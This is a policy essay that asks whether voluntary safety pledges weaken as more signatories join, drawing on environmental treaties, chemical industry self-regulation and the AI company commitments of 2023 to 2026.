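Later research supports parts of the 2013 study and contradicts others. Bellelli and colleagues describe a 2016 analysis by Gabriele Spilker and Vally Koubi, two of the 2013 study's four authors, which covered the decisions of 162 countries on 220 treaties and accounted for the size of the majority each parliament needed. Stricter treaties again attracted fewer ratifications, and assistance again helped. But *Ratification of Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, by Koubi, Mohrenberg and Bernauer, reports that the 2016 analysis also found ratification less likely when treaties included monitoring, enforcement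 and dispute settlement, which had seemed harmless in the 2013 study. Because the two studies have overlapping authors and similar definitions, their different results on these features suggest that the answer depends heavily on method.

In a 2012 working paper on 55 agreements, Leinaweaver found that those with precise numerical targets tended to get more ratifications, supposedly because the targets made the commitment more credible. Agreements that took effect only once enough countries had joined also tended to get more ratifications. AI companies could likewise have a pledge take effect only once enough of them had signed, which would ease a leading developer's fear of testing for longer than its rivals.

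Koubi and colleagues studied 154 countries and 178 treaties from 1950 to 2011 and found that countries were more likely to ratify treaties that let campaign groups and other non-government bodies take part in members' meetings. This is some evidence that members will tolerate outsiders at their meetings, although attending a meeting reveals much less than access to an unreleased AI model would.

Bellelli and colleagues conclude that research confirms that stricter agreements encourage free-riding, and that some features, including monitoring and small penalties, can make a treaty more effective without driving countries away. The second claim goes further than the evidence from the 211 treaties, which covered ratifications, not pollution. Elsewhere they are more cautious and say that the evidence is too limited to confirm or refute the theory, mainly because researchers struggle to compare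 how strict treaties are. Almost nobody has measured depth, and it is often unclear whether a treaty asks for more than its members would have done without it.

There is also evidence that countries tend to follow one another in ratifying treaties. In one study of 258 agreements, a country's probability of ratifying rose by as much as 80% if all its neighbours had ratified. Simple free-riding would make a country less likely to ratify once its neighbours had. If AI companies behave similarly, imitation and pressure could add signatories to a pledge without any change to its wording, so the number of signatories would be a poor guide to how far its sponsors had compromised.

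### A chemical industry code without penalties

The treaty studies deal with who joins. The best-documented case of what members do after joining is Responsible Care, which the American chemical industry created in 1989. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with an unfavourable opinion of the industry rose from 40% to 58%. Most Americans did not distinguish between chemical companies, so no firm could repair its reputation alone. Jennifer Nash, who surveyed the environmental codes of American trade associations, found that such codes emerged in industries that the public and government regarded as untrustworthy, out of control or inherently unsafe.

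The Chemical Manufacturers Association made Responsible Care a condition of membership. The program had ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices, so it was much more detailed than most AI pledges. The codes specified what firms had to set up but let them choose their own targets. The pollution code required continuing reductions in waste without giving an amount, and a firm could comply by using less paper in its offices. A board member called the association's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Firms assessed their own progress once a year, with no outside check required, and the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the requirements.

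King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme against government data on toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996. The data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms, of which 130 took part in the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with those expected of a plant of the same size in the same line of business. Members were generally bigger than non-members, so raw totals would have made them look dirty merely because of their size.

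Members were dirtier than comparable non-members, and more of them worked in the dirtier branches of the industry. King and Lenox think that such firms had the most to gain from joining. After an accident, a firm could point to its membership as evidence that it had followed accepted practice. A shared code could also make careful and careless companies look alike. They also mention a less cynical explanation, that firms with the most to improve could learn the most from the others.

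The 1990 comparison, however, partly shows what sort of firm already belonged to the association rather than which firms chose to join Responsible Care, because existing members had to accept the programme or leave. The firms that entered between 1991 and 1996 are a better test. They too were dirtier than the firms that stayed out, and King and Lenox found little to distinguish them from the founding members. In their figures, though, well-known names were much more common among the 1990 members than among outsiders, but not clearly more common among later entrants than among outsiders. King and Lenox found no rush of dirty firms into the programme and no departure of clean ones.

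Members of Responsible Care improved no faster than other firms after joining. Once the programme began, non-members increased their yearly rate of emission cuts by about 11 percentage points, and members by less than 2. Members also improved more slowly in an analysis that ranked firms against others in the same line of business. That gap was small, at about a tenth of the typical variation between firms, and it was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm with its own record. This last comparison relies on firms that joined or left the programme during the period, and their performance did not clearly change when they did. The evidence that Responsible Care failed to speed up its members' improvement is therefore stronger than the evidence that it slowed them down.

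Both results warrant some caution. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully than other firms, which would have made them look dirtier. King and Lenox could explain only a small part of the variation in improvement, because pollution often falls suddenly when a plant installs new equipment and then stays level for years. The codes also covered more than emissions, and the whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Responsible Care may have helped outsiders more than members, by drawing attention to firms that had not joined.

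Responsible Care fits poorly with the idea that pledges become shallower as membership grows. It seems to have been shallow from the beginning, at least on pollution, and adding 30 firms did not noticeably change what kind of company belonged. King and Lenox blame the lack of penalties, and nothing in their results suggests that the same code would have worked better with fewer members.

### Expulsion and outside audits

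If missing penalties were the problem, codes with penalties should have attracted better firms. In *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection*, Lenox and Nash (2003) compared four trade association programmes, including Responsible Care. They found adverse selection, in which a programme tends to attract firms that need it for cover, where associations did little to punish members who ignored the code. They concluded that a credible threat of expulsion could prevent it. The study compared who joined, so it does not establish that members then improved. With only four programmes, the effect of the threat of expulsion is also hard to separate from other differences between the industries.

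American nuclear operators inspect and criticise one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a stricter arrangement that King and Lenox contrast with Responsible Care. The political scientist Joseph Rees credited the institute with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. It twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. It had fewer members than Responsible Care, and regulation spared them much of the usual competition. Any of these conditions might explain its success, so the institute is weak evidence that private inspection would work without a regulator to enforce it.

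The environmental standard ISO 14001 provides a more direct test of outside audits, because plants can claim it only after an auditor has certified them. Potoski and Prakash compared nearly 3,700 American facilities subject to the Clean Air Act and found that certified plants complied with the law better than they would have without joining. They accounted for each plant's earlier record and for the possibility that better-run plants were more likely to seek certification. The previous result concerns toxic emissions, while this one concerns compliance with a law that inspectors already enforced, so the two don't contradict each other. Together they fit the view that a certificate is worth more when someone other than the member has to approve it.

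Antitrust law limits how far competitors can jointly punish a member of their association, and an association that depends on its members' fees will hesitate to expel them. King and Lenox therefore proposed that "informed outsiders" should check on members, meaning regulators, independent certifiers, or journalists and campaign groups with access to good data.

Responsible Care later moved in that direction. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry told its critics that it had replaced the old codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. In his own account in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that credited the research with a direct role in the reforms. Criticism from people who could measure the failure seems to have prompted changes that the association's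 gentle pressure had not, though this evidence shows only that the rules changed, not that pollution fell.

### When late joiners do less

Unlike the four-programme comparison and the ISO study, *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality* (Delmas and Montes-Sancho, 2010) separates early members from late ones. It examines the Climate Challenge, an agreement between the US Department of Energy and electric utilities to limit greenhouse gas emissions in the second half of the 1990s. Overall, participants cut their emissions no more than utilities that stayed out, but early joiners did more than late joiners, whose cooperation was largely symbolic. Early joiners had also faced stronger political pressure in their home states.

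Of all these cases, the Climate Challenge looks most like a composition effect. The early joiners kept up their efforts after the others arrived, so the case does not show that the newcomers corrupted the programme. It also does not show that joining late made a utility do less. Companies under pressure from state politicians had reasons both to sign quickly and to cut emissions, and might have cut them without any agreement. The programme did not expel those who did little, so we cannot tell whether a stricter one would have kept the late joiners out or made them do more.

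The UN Global Compact, launched in 2000, is broader and vaguer. Thousands of companies have signed its principles on human rights, labour and the environment, and the UN later added one on corruption. Berliner and Prakash (2015), in *"Bluewashing" the Firm?*, compared American members with non-members over the Compact's first decade. Members did worse than non-members on the costly and fundamental aspects of human rights and environmental performance, and improved only on more superficial ones. The study doesn't show whether companies that signed later did less than those that signed earlier.

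The Compact expels many companies for failing to file an annual progress report, but a company can remain a member by describing its efforts, however modest. Expulsion therefore does little about firms that file reports without changing their practices. A pledge that removed AI developers for failing to publish a safety framework would have the same weakness unless someone also judged the framework's content.

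### How far the lessons reach AI developers

The small number of leading AI developers is a reason to expect better results than Responsible Care achieved. In a group of six or sixteen, each company can see who is missing, and one or two may care enough about the common reputation to do more than their share. King and Lenox expected large companies such as Du Pont to do this in chemicals. In this respect AI is closer to nuclear power, although AI developers compete to release better models every few months and nuclear operators had no similar competition.

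The small number of signatories also makes evidence harder to produce. King and Lenox studied some 1,500 firms and still explained little of the variation between them. With sixteen signatories, a single company that improves or slips for its own reasons can change the average enough to look like a trend. Comparing early and late signatories of the AI pledges can tell us about those companies, but the results cannot be as statistically strong as those of the chemical study.

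AI also differs in how fast it changes. The chemicals in the emissions study stayed the same for ten years, and some treaties had decades to gather ratifications. An AI company that kept its 2023 promise to the letter might by 2026 be running tests that no longer reveal much about its newest models. A pledge can therefore become shallower without dilution or backsliding, because normal practice now exceeds it or because it no longer suits newer models. The older cases are little help in judging how quickly this happens.

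The most attractive features of treaties also do not transfer easily to AI pledges. Financial assistance brought in developing countries that could not otherwise afford to comply, but OpenAI and Google are not short of money. Help with testing might still matter to a small developer. Ratification gives a country time to consider what compliance would involve after its government has signed, whereas an AI company usually has no further step to complete after the announcement.

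The most worrying difference is that outsiders can see less of what AI companies do. American law required chemical plants to report their emissions whether or not they had joined Responsible Care, which allowed two academics, King and Lenox, to discover that the programme was not working. They remarked that a similar investigation would be almost impossible in many industries, and this is mostly true of AI. No public register records how long each developer tested a model, how many researchers it assigned to the work or how well it guards its weights, and much of what is known comes from the companies themselves. An AI company that signed a pledge only to look responsible would be harder to catch than a chemical firm was in 1990, and a careful company would find it harder to prove that it was different.

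## What changed when companies joined the White House and Seoul pledges

Outsiders can see little of what AI companies do about safety, but they can read the pledges the companies signed. The White House commitments of 2023 and the Seoul commitments of 2024 both gained signatories after their launch, so we can compare the wording before and after the new companies joined. The Frontier Model Forum, a group founded by some of the same companies, also grew, and unlike the two pledges, it has entry rules.

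### Eight promises and three rounds of signatories

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the White House commitments in July 2023. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight promises. The companies would:

1. test models for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, using their own staff and outside experts;
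2. share information about risks, and about attempts to get round safeguards, with each other and with governments;
3. invest in cybersecurity and in protection against insiders who might steal unreleased model weights;
4. reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses, for example with prizes;
5. develop watermarks or other ways for people to tell that AI made a picture or a recording;
6. publish reports on what their models can and cannot do, and on suitable and unsuitable uses;
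7. give priority to research on harms to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy;
8. develop advanced AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Some of these commitments contain firm duties. The third, for example, limits access to model weights to staff whose work requires it. The eighth requires little that an AI company would not do anyway. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the wording was often too vague to show what a company would have to do to keep a promise.

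Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed the White House pledge in September 2023. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). The companies intended their promises to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues. Wang and colleagues note that the promises outlasted President Biden's executive order on AI, which the next administration rescinded.

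### Which models the promises cover

Promises 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6 apply only to certain models, and the White House changed which ones between the first two rounds. In July, they applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the White House gave GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 as examples of that frontier. The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), applied them to any generative model more powerful than the company's own previous best.

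Take OpenAI, the developer of GPT-4, and Cohere, a smaller Canadian company that signed in September. Suppose a single number could measure a model's power, and OpenAI's best released model scored 100, the highest in the industry, while Cohere's best scored 60. These scores are invented, and the White House did not specify how to measure power.

| New model | Do the July promises apply? | Do the September promises apply? |
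|---|---|---|
| OpenAI releases a model that scores 120 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI releases a cheaper model that scores 90 | No | No |
| Cohere releases a model that scores 75 | No | Yes |
| Cohere releases a model that scores 110 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI releases a model that scores 120 but keeps one that scores 140 for internal use | Yes | Probably not |

The July scope would have covered almost none of Cohere's models. Cohere could have released a series of improved models without testing any of them, as long as each was less powerful than the best on the market. Under the September scope, the promises apply whenever a new Cohere model is more powerful than the company's previous best. For OpenAI, the industry leader, the two scopes usually have the same effect. Any model that meets the July threshold should also meet the September one, because a company's best released model cannot be more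 powerful than the industry's best released model.

The last row is an exception. In July the comparison was with models that companies had released, but in September it was with models the company had "produced", which could include unreleased ones. A developer with a stronger unreleased model could then release something better than anything on the market without the five promises applying. This was probably a drafting accident, but it matters more the longer companies hold back their best models.

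Both versions also depend on what "current" means. If it refers to the date of signing, the July threshold stays at the level of GPT-4, and fairly ordinary models will eventually pass it. If it refers to the date of each new release, the July threshold rises whenever a company takes the lead, and a company has to act only when it overtakes all the others. On the second reading, a July signatory that never took the lead, possibly including Inflection, had no duties under five of its eight promises.

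The White House strengthened the pledge by widening its scope as the number of signatories more than doubled, but this is weak evidence against a trade-off between depth and numbers. Most of the newcomers were well behind the frontier or did not mainly build models, so they would have promised very little under the July scope, and officials had an obvious reason to widen it. The wider scope may also have added little work for the newcomers, since a weak model needs less testing than a strong one.

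### Softer phrases in the September version

The White House also added some softer phrases in September. The introduction now recognised that companies have different responsibilities depending on their role in developing AI. That is reasonable, because a company that mainly designs chips, such as Nvidia, has fewer model weights to protect. Wang and colleagues also thought some promises did not suit some signatories, and recommended different promises for different kinds of company. But the White House did not specify which company had which responsibilities, so each could decide for itself.

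A second change affected the promise to test models. In July the companies agreed to give significant attention to a list of dangers, from biological weapons to models that copy themselves. The September version added "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". This is reasonable for a picture generator, which doesn't need to be tested for the ability to copy itself, but riskier for a general-purpose chatbot, because a developer often can't know what a model is capable of until it has tested it.

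The third change required testing and information sharing to be consistent with privacy laws, regulations and contracts. Companies must obey the law anyway, but they choose their contracts, and one could sign a confidentiality agreement that stops it from sharing what it finds. The phrase probably did little harm, because the sentences it qualifies imposed little duty to begin with. The one in the first promise says that companies understand the importance of testing, and the one in the second describes what an information-sharing forum "can" do. Promises 3 to 8 have the same wording in both versions.

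Cohere therefore promised more under the September text than it would have under the July text. If the September text applied to OpenAI at all, it hardly changed the scope of OpenAI's pledge and slightly softened the testing promise. Wang and colleagues write that the White House "modified the scope of the commitments", which suggests a single revised pledge. But the White House announced a second round of commitments from eight companies, and the first seven may have stayed under the July text, in which case no early signatory's promise became weaker.

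It is also unclear which version Apple signed, because the White House announced its signature without specifying one. On the stricter reading of the July text, Apple promised to test a new model only if it was better than everyone else's. Under the September text, it promised to test any major release that was better than its own previous best.

The newcomers may have asked for the softer phrases. IBM, Salesforce and Palantir sell software to businesses and governments under contract, so an exception for contracts would suit them. But Microsoft and Amazon, which signed in July, also have many such contracts, and a government lawyer could have added the phrase without any company asking.

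### The Seoul commitments and their thresholds

Nine of the sixteen companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 were American, and the others came from Canada, France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China, according to TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit*. All seven of the original White House companies signed, as did Cohere and IBM, which had joined the White House commitments later. The other seven signatories, G42, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai, had not signed the White House commitments.

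The UK government published eight commitments, grouped under three outcomes.

| Outcome | What each company promises |
|---|---|
| It manages risks | I. Assess risks before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training |
| | II. Set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable |
| | III. Explain how its safeguards will keep risks within those thresholds |
| | IV. Set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold, and in the extreme not develop or deploy the model |
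| | V. Keep investing in its ability to do all of this |
| It is accountable | VI. Assign people and resources to the work, and keep its internal rules under review |
| It is transparent | VII. Publish how it is carrying out I to VI, unless this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a disproportionate degree |
| | VIII. Explain how outsiders take part in assessing its risks, "if at all" |

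The fourth Seoul commitment is the most demanding in either pledge. Companies agreed to hold a model back if they could not make it safe enough. The White House companies had promised to test their models, but not to act on the results. Ee and O'Brien noted in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* (2023) that the White House text did not explain how test results would affect decisions to release a model.

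However, each company decides what counts as safe enough. Suppose two companies have built similar models, and each estimates that its model adds 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack. The first has set its threshold at 1 in 10,000, so it must cut the risk to a tenth or keep the model off the market. The second has set its threshold at 1 in 100, so it can release its model straight away and still keep the same promise. The law firm Freshfields also understood the text to let each company judge which risks were intolerable, in *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024).

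The text limits this freedom somewhat. A company must explain how it chose its thresholds, give specific examples of intolerable risks, and take account of advice from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate". It should also be possible to check whether a model has passed a threshold. A company with a very lax threshold would therefore have to publish and defend it. But companies may define thresholds by what a model can do, by estimates of risk, by the safeguards in place or by where people use the model, so an outsider may be unable to tell which of two companies is stricter. Companies may also revise their approach as long as they publish their reasons.

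On the last day of the summit, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union agreed to work towards shared thresholds. These could have made the pledge more uniform and brought back the choice between depth and the number of signatories, which Gilligan argues can be avoided when signatories can commit to different levels.

### Four more names on the Seoul list

The list grew to twenty companies on 7 February 2025, when Nvidia, Magic AI, MiniMax and 01.ai joined, according to MLex (2025). MiniMax and 01.ai raised the number of Chinese signatories from one to three. The UK government recorded the new names as the only update since publication, so the wording seems to have stayed the same.

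The date is a little odd because signatories had to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris, which took place the following week. The four newcomers therefore had only a few days, unless they already had a framework or had agreed a later deadline. The UK government may have cared more about announcing a longer list before the summit than about whether the new companies could meet the deadline, but the companies may equally have prepared for months before their names appeared.

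The twenty companies may not have made equally deep promises, even though the pledge's wording stayed the same, because a newcomer could write looser limits into its own framework. Detecting this would require comparing the thresholds in the newcomers' frameworks with those of the first sixteen companies, which is difficult if they use different measures.

The Seoul pledge also requires less of some signatories because it applies only to general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones. On the invented scale, it would cover an OpenAI model that scores 100 or more but not a Cohere model that scores 75. For a company behind the frontier, this scope is almost as narrow as the White House's July 2023 scope and much narrower than its September one. Such a company still seems to have to publish a safety framework, but the framework could simply describe what the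 company would do if it caught up.

The British and South Korean governments may have chosen this scope to avoid burdening companies whose models pose little extra danger. The scope also let companies behind the frontier join without having to do much.

### A club with entry rules

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, five days after the White House announcement of July 2023. Ee and O'Brien noted that Amazon, Meta and Inflection had signed the White House pledge but not joined the Forum. According to the Forum, Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024, one day before the Seoul announcement. Two years later, the Forum's executive director told a congressional subcommittee that it still had those six members (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

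The founders restricted membership from the start. A copy of their statement on Longterm Wiki opens membership to organisations that develop and deploy frontier models and show a strong commitment to their safety. The current rules, in the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*, are more detailed. An applicant must:

- show that it has the expertise and resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale;
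- acknowledge publicly that these models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish guidelines for assessing and reducing them;
- show that it reviews the safety of its models, and that a review may delay or suspend a release;
- show that it supports safety research, including evaluations by third parties;
- take part in the Forum's workshops and activities, and help to fund its safety work for at least three years.

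The safety rules have become more specific. The rule on ability may have become looser, because its wording changed from "develop and deploy" to "develop or deploy", which might let in a company that mainly offers other developers' models to customers. The Forum does not date its current rules, so it is unclear whether they changed before or after Amazon and Meta joined.

The Frontier Model Forum's members took on more duties after the group expanded. The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing* describes an agreement, signed by all six members in March 2025, to share information about weaknesses in models, attempts to break into or manipulate them, and dangerous abilities such as helping with biological weapons. By February 2026, according to the Forum's *Progress Update*, members had shared information about security flaws and collections of "jailbreaks", which are tricks for getting round a model's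 safeguards.

This is a small example of a group taking on more after gaining members, but it calls for caution. Only two companies joined, and both were among the richest in the industry. Meserole calls it a voluntary side agreement. The Forum says it enables members to share, but has published no minimum that each must contribute. The Forum is also the only source for what its members have shared.

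Adding companies to a pledge might encourage deeper promises to share information but discourage deeper promises to delay products for safety testing. A jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on another's, so members gain directly from each other's reports, and they gain more when there are more members. But a company that delays a product for testing may lose customers to one that doesn't.

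The entry rules may also have led Amazon or Meta to adopt new safety practices to qualify, but neither company's preparations are public.

The Forum now plans to try sharing information with non-member companies, beginning with other frontier developers, which would widen one activity without relaxing the entry rules. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a separate standards body without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. All three are founders of the Forum, so their setting up a smaller group would fit the theory that companies willing to do more leave the others behind. They might also want a body with a different job, since the Forum has mainly shared information and funded research.

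### What happened before anyone signed

When Apple joined the White House commitments, fifteen companies had already signed them, and Apple had little chance to bargain over the wording. The four companies that joined the Seoul list in 2025 were probably in the same position. A company considering a finished pledge can only accept the text or stay away, so the text would stay the same even if deeper promises put companies off. Any bargaining would have happened earlier, when officials were deciding what to ask of the companies they most wanted.

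Nobody who took part seems to have published an account of that bargaining. The official record for the White House commitments is short. In May 2023 the President and Vice President met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the White House later held a cybersecurity meeting at the companies' request. It also consulted twenty governments while developing the commitments. *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023), an Associated Press report published by PBS, describes the safeguards as "brokered" by the administration. That word suggests negotiation, but one reporter's word choice is weak evidence.

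The finished text is better evidence. The companies disagreed about whether developers should let anyone download and modify their most advanced models, and Ee and O'Brien pointed out that the commitments contain no rule on this. Meta had released some of its models this way, while most of the other companies were more reluctant. Some experts wanted a rule. Tim Fist, a fellow at a Washington think tank, argued in a CNAS (2023) comment that developers should probably face limits on distributing models that could threaten national security.

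Meta might well have refused to sign a pledge with a strict rule, so the sponsors seem to have weakened the pledge before anyone signed it. But the government may not yet have decided its own position on openly available models. In July 2024, a year after the announcement, the Commerce Department was still about to release a report on their benefits and risks. The pledge also covers labelling AI-made pictures and sound but not text, and Ee and O'Brien could not tell whether the reason was technical difficulty or politics.

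Officials could also have fitted the text to the signatories without anyone demanding a concession. *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, notes that several companies already tested their models and published some information about them while withholding other details. Officials who start from what companies already do, perhaps because they have less than three months between the first meeting and the announcement, will produce a text that all the companies can sign.

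The Seoul commitments seem to be based on the White House text. In addition to making eight numbered commitments, the Seoul companies affirmed a list of "current best practices" that repeats all eight White House promises in the same order. The list leaves out most of the detail, such as who may have access to model weights. Nine of the sixteen companies had already made these promises to the White House, so this part of the pledge added almost nothing for them. The risk thresholds went well beyond the White House text, but each company could set its own.

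## How pledges with long and short lists of signatories differ

The wording of a finished pledge rarely changes much when a new company joins, so comparing separate pledges may be a better test. If longer lists lead to shallower pledges, pledges with short lists should require more of companies than pledges with long ones. The three pledges of autumn 2026 are useful for this comparison because they came close together and their sponsors approached many of the same companies.

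### The Washington accord

The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as a one-page pact that is "deliberately light-touch". Most of the wording appears in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Each company commits to four layers of controls and audits:

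1. internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment, and that keep them from hacking into other systems;
2. an internal team with the power to check that the controls work and to have faults fixed;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator who makes the same check;
4. an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

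The auditor assesses only whether the controls work as the company intends. Suppose a company's control against chemical weapons consists of asking each new model twenty questions about nerve agents. The auditor could confirm that staff asked all twenty and recorded the answers. The company, or the shared standards that the six companies agreed to work on at regular meetings, would determine whether twenty questions are enough. The companies also promise to fix any problems that the checks uncover, but not to hold a model back in the meantime.

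Meta drafted the pledge and meant to sign it. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traces the idea to a conversation Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had at a state dinner the week before. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, adds that Zuckerberg circulated a draft before the White House lunch where the executives agreed to it, and that Jensen Huang of Nvidia helped gather support. Two people familiar with the meeting told Politico that Huang and administration officials had also helped shape the text. Zuckerberg called the result "an accord that the whole industry could come to".

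This is the most direct evidence from any AI pledge that an author chose modest terms to attract signatories, but it only shows what Zuckerberg was aiming for. Nobody seems to have published an earlier draft, so he may never have considered a stricter clause.

He also fell short of his aim. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but neither company signed. Both companies had signed the 2023 and Seoul pledges, so a light text is unlikely to have put them off. They may have wanted more time, since about a week passed between the idea and the signing. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who had called for slower development, signed and told reporters that the accord was only "a start". A company that wants more will often accept a weak text if the alternative is no text, so a shared promise can end up close to what the most reluctant signatory will accept.

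The accord has no penalties. Trump told reporters that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with harmful uses of AI. Duball noted that he left out the Federal Trade Commission. That agency is best placed to treat a broken public promise as deception because it can act against companies that mislead the public.

The government has nevertheless asked for more since September. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October the task force overseeing the accord told AI companies to report incidents. None of the four layers mentions reporting to the government. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force.

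On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed dates for all four layers. According to Stan's summary of the White House statement, besides meeting the December and January deadlines already described, each company will "aim to hold" a meeting of its board committee by 31 January 2027, a softer promise than the others.

Oddly, each company has to hire its auditor a month before it needs standards for the auditor to apply. LaCasse calls the dates binding, while the Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) calls the accord itself nonbinding, but the difference is mostly one of tone because there is no penalty.

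Even so, the six signatories accepted more precise duties about nine weeks after signing, and none left. Starting with a modest text and tightening it later may allow a pledge to be both deep and widely signed. The accord isn't enough to tell whether this works, because no one else joined and nobody knows how many would have signed the December version in September.

### The Paris Call

President Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. Governments and companies signed the same text, which has duties for each. In the copy published by Government.nl, developers of frontier models make two fairly firm promises. They will disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and build a way to switch off any model "within their control", including models still in training or used only by their own staff.

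The remaining commitments are weaker. Developers will support evaluation by independent experts "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the same sentence includes the exemption for existing practices quoted earlier. They only "recognize the importance" of real-time monitoring and of protecting internal researchers who report problems, which does not commit them to doing either.

Without the words "within their control", Mistral AI, Black Forest Labs and Hugging Face could not have kept the shutdown promise. Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs publish some of their models for anyone to download, and Hugging Face runs the best-known website for sharing such models. Nobody can switch off a copy on a stranger's computer. Developers also acknowledge the danger of people stripping the safeguards out of a model, while "preserving the benefits of open-weight development". The 2023 White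 House commitments did not cover this subject. In Paris, the drafters mentioned it but set no rule.

The signatories commit to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities have set or recognised, under the oversight of those authorities. This clause would add depth only in a country whose authorities recognise a standard without enforcing it, although it looks much stricter than anything in the Washington accord. Companies already have to follow standards that are law, and the clause requires nothing of them where no standards exist.

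CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said that the declaration lacks teeth, and Stanciuc noted that the signatories had not agreed on any shared limits on risk. Neither the United States nor China signed, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. Amazon, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI are also missing from the company lists. Some American companies may have been reluctant to sign a foreign government's text that their own government had not signed, but Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI did sign.

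The published copies disagree about who signed:

| Version | Companies | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian government, 9 November | 10 | 6 |
| Stanciuc's press report, 10 November | 10 | 6 |
| Dutch government, 10 November | 9 (without Sakana AI) | 9 (adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) |

The Dutch copy includes the word "verification" and the Canadian copy does not, but this is probably not a sign that the text grew stricter as more governments joined. The word also appears in the French presidency's version, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November. Unless French officials edited their page later, the Canadian government probably published a slightly older draft.

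Anthropic and OpenAI signed in both Washington and Paris, so their commitments can be compared more directly. In September they had promised to hire an external auditor, without any "where appropriate", so they did not need the qualifying phrases in Paris to accept outside scrutiny. Some of the other signatories may have needed them. Synthesia makes videos with artificial presenters and Black Forest Labs makes image generators. A full independent evaluation would cost such firms more in proportion to their size, and the public would learn less from it. That would fit the idea that a wider membership weakens a pledge. But the phrases might equally protect arrangements that Anthropic and OpenAI already had with government testing bodies, in which case it would be the largest signatories who wanted them.

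### The Dumfries House Principles

King Charles invited AI leaders to Dumfries House, a Scottish estate, in September 2026 to ask whether they could agree on common principles. The Ditchley Foundation then held confidential talks with participants and published ten principles on 4 December. The King said the talks had involved "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement", according to LaCasse, but did not say what the disagreements were about.

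*King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the principles. They say that AI should serve people and the environment, and be safe, honest and transparent by design. They describe caution at the frontier as common sense. Humans must stay accountable where the stakes are highest, and anyone with power over the technology should be accountable for it. Society should share the benefits and burdens fairly, and AI can and should create more fulfilling work and widen access to education.

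It is hard to think of anything a company might do that would clearly break these principles. A developer that released a powerful model after a week of testing could say it had been cautious, because the principles don't specify how much caution is enough. The Ditchley Foundation offers them as values and limits against which people can judge their choices, not as a system of regulation.

Reports differ on whether any company signed the Dumfries House Principles. LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories. The New Statesman's *Tech leaders agree to Dumfries House Principles for AI development* (2026), from Ghana, reports that big technology firms agreed to all ten principles. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) describes companies that helped to develop them. Faisal (2026), in *King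 Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, states that the principles have no list of signatories and no means of enforcement, which matches Ditchley's own announcement. A company that took part can therefore benefit from its association with the principles without having signed them.

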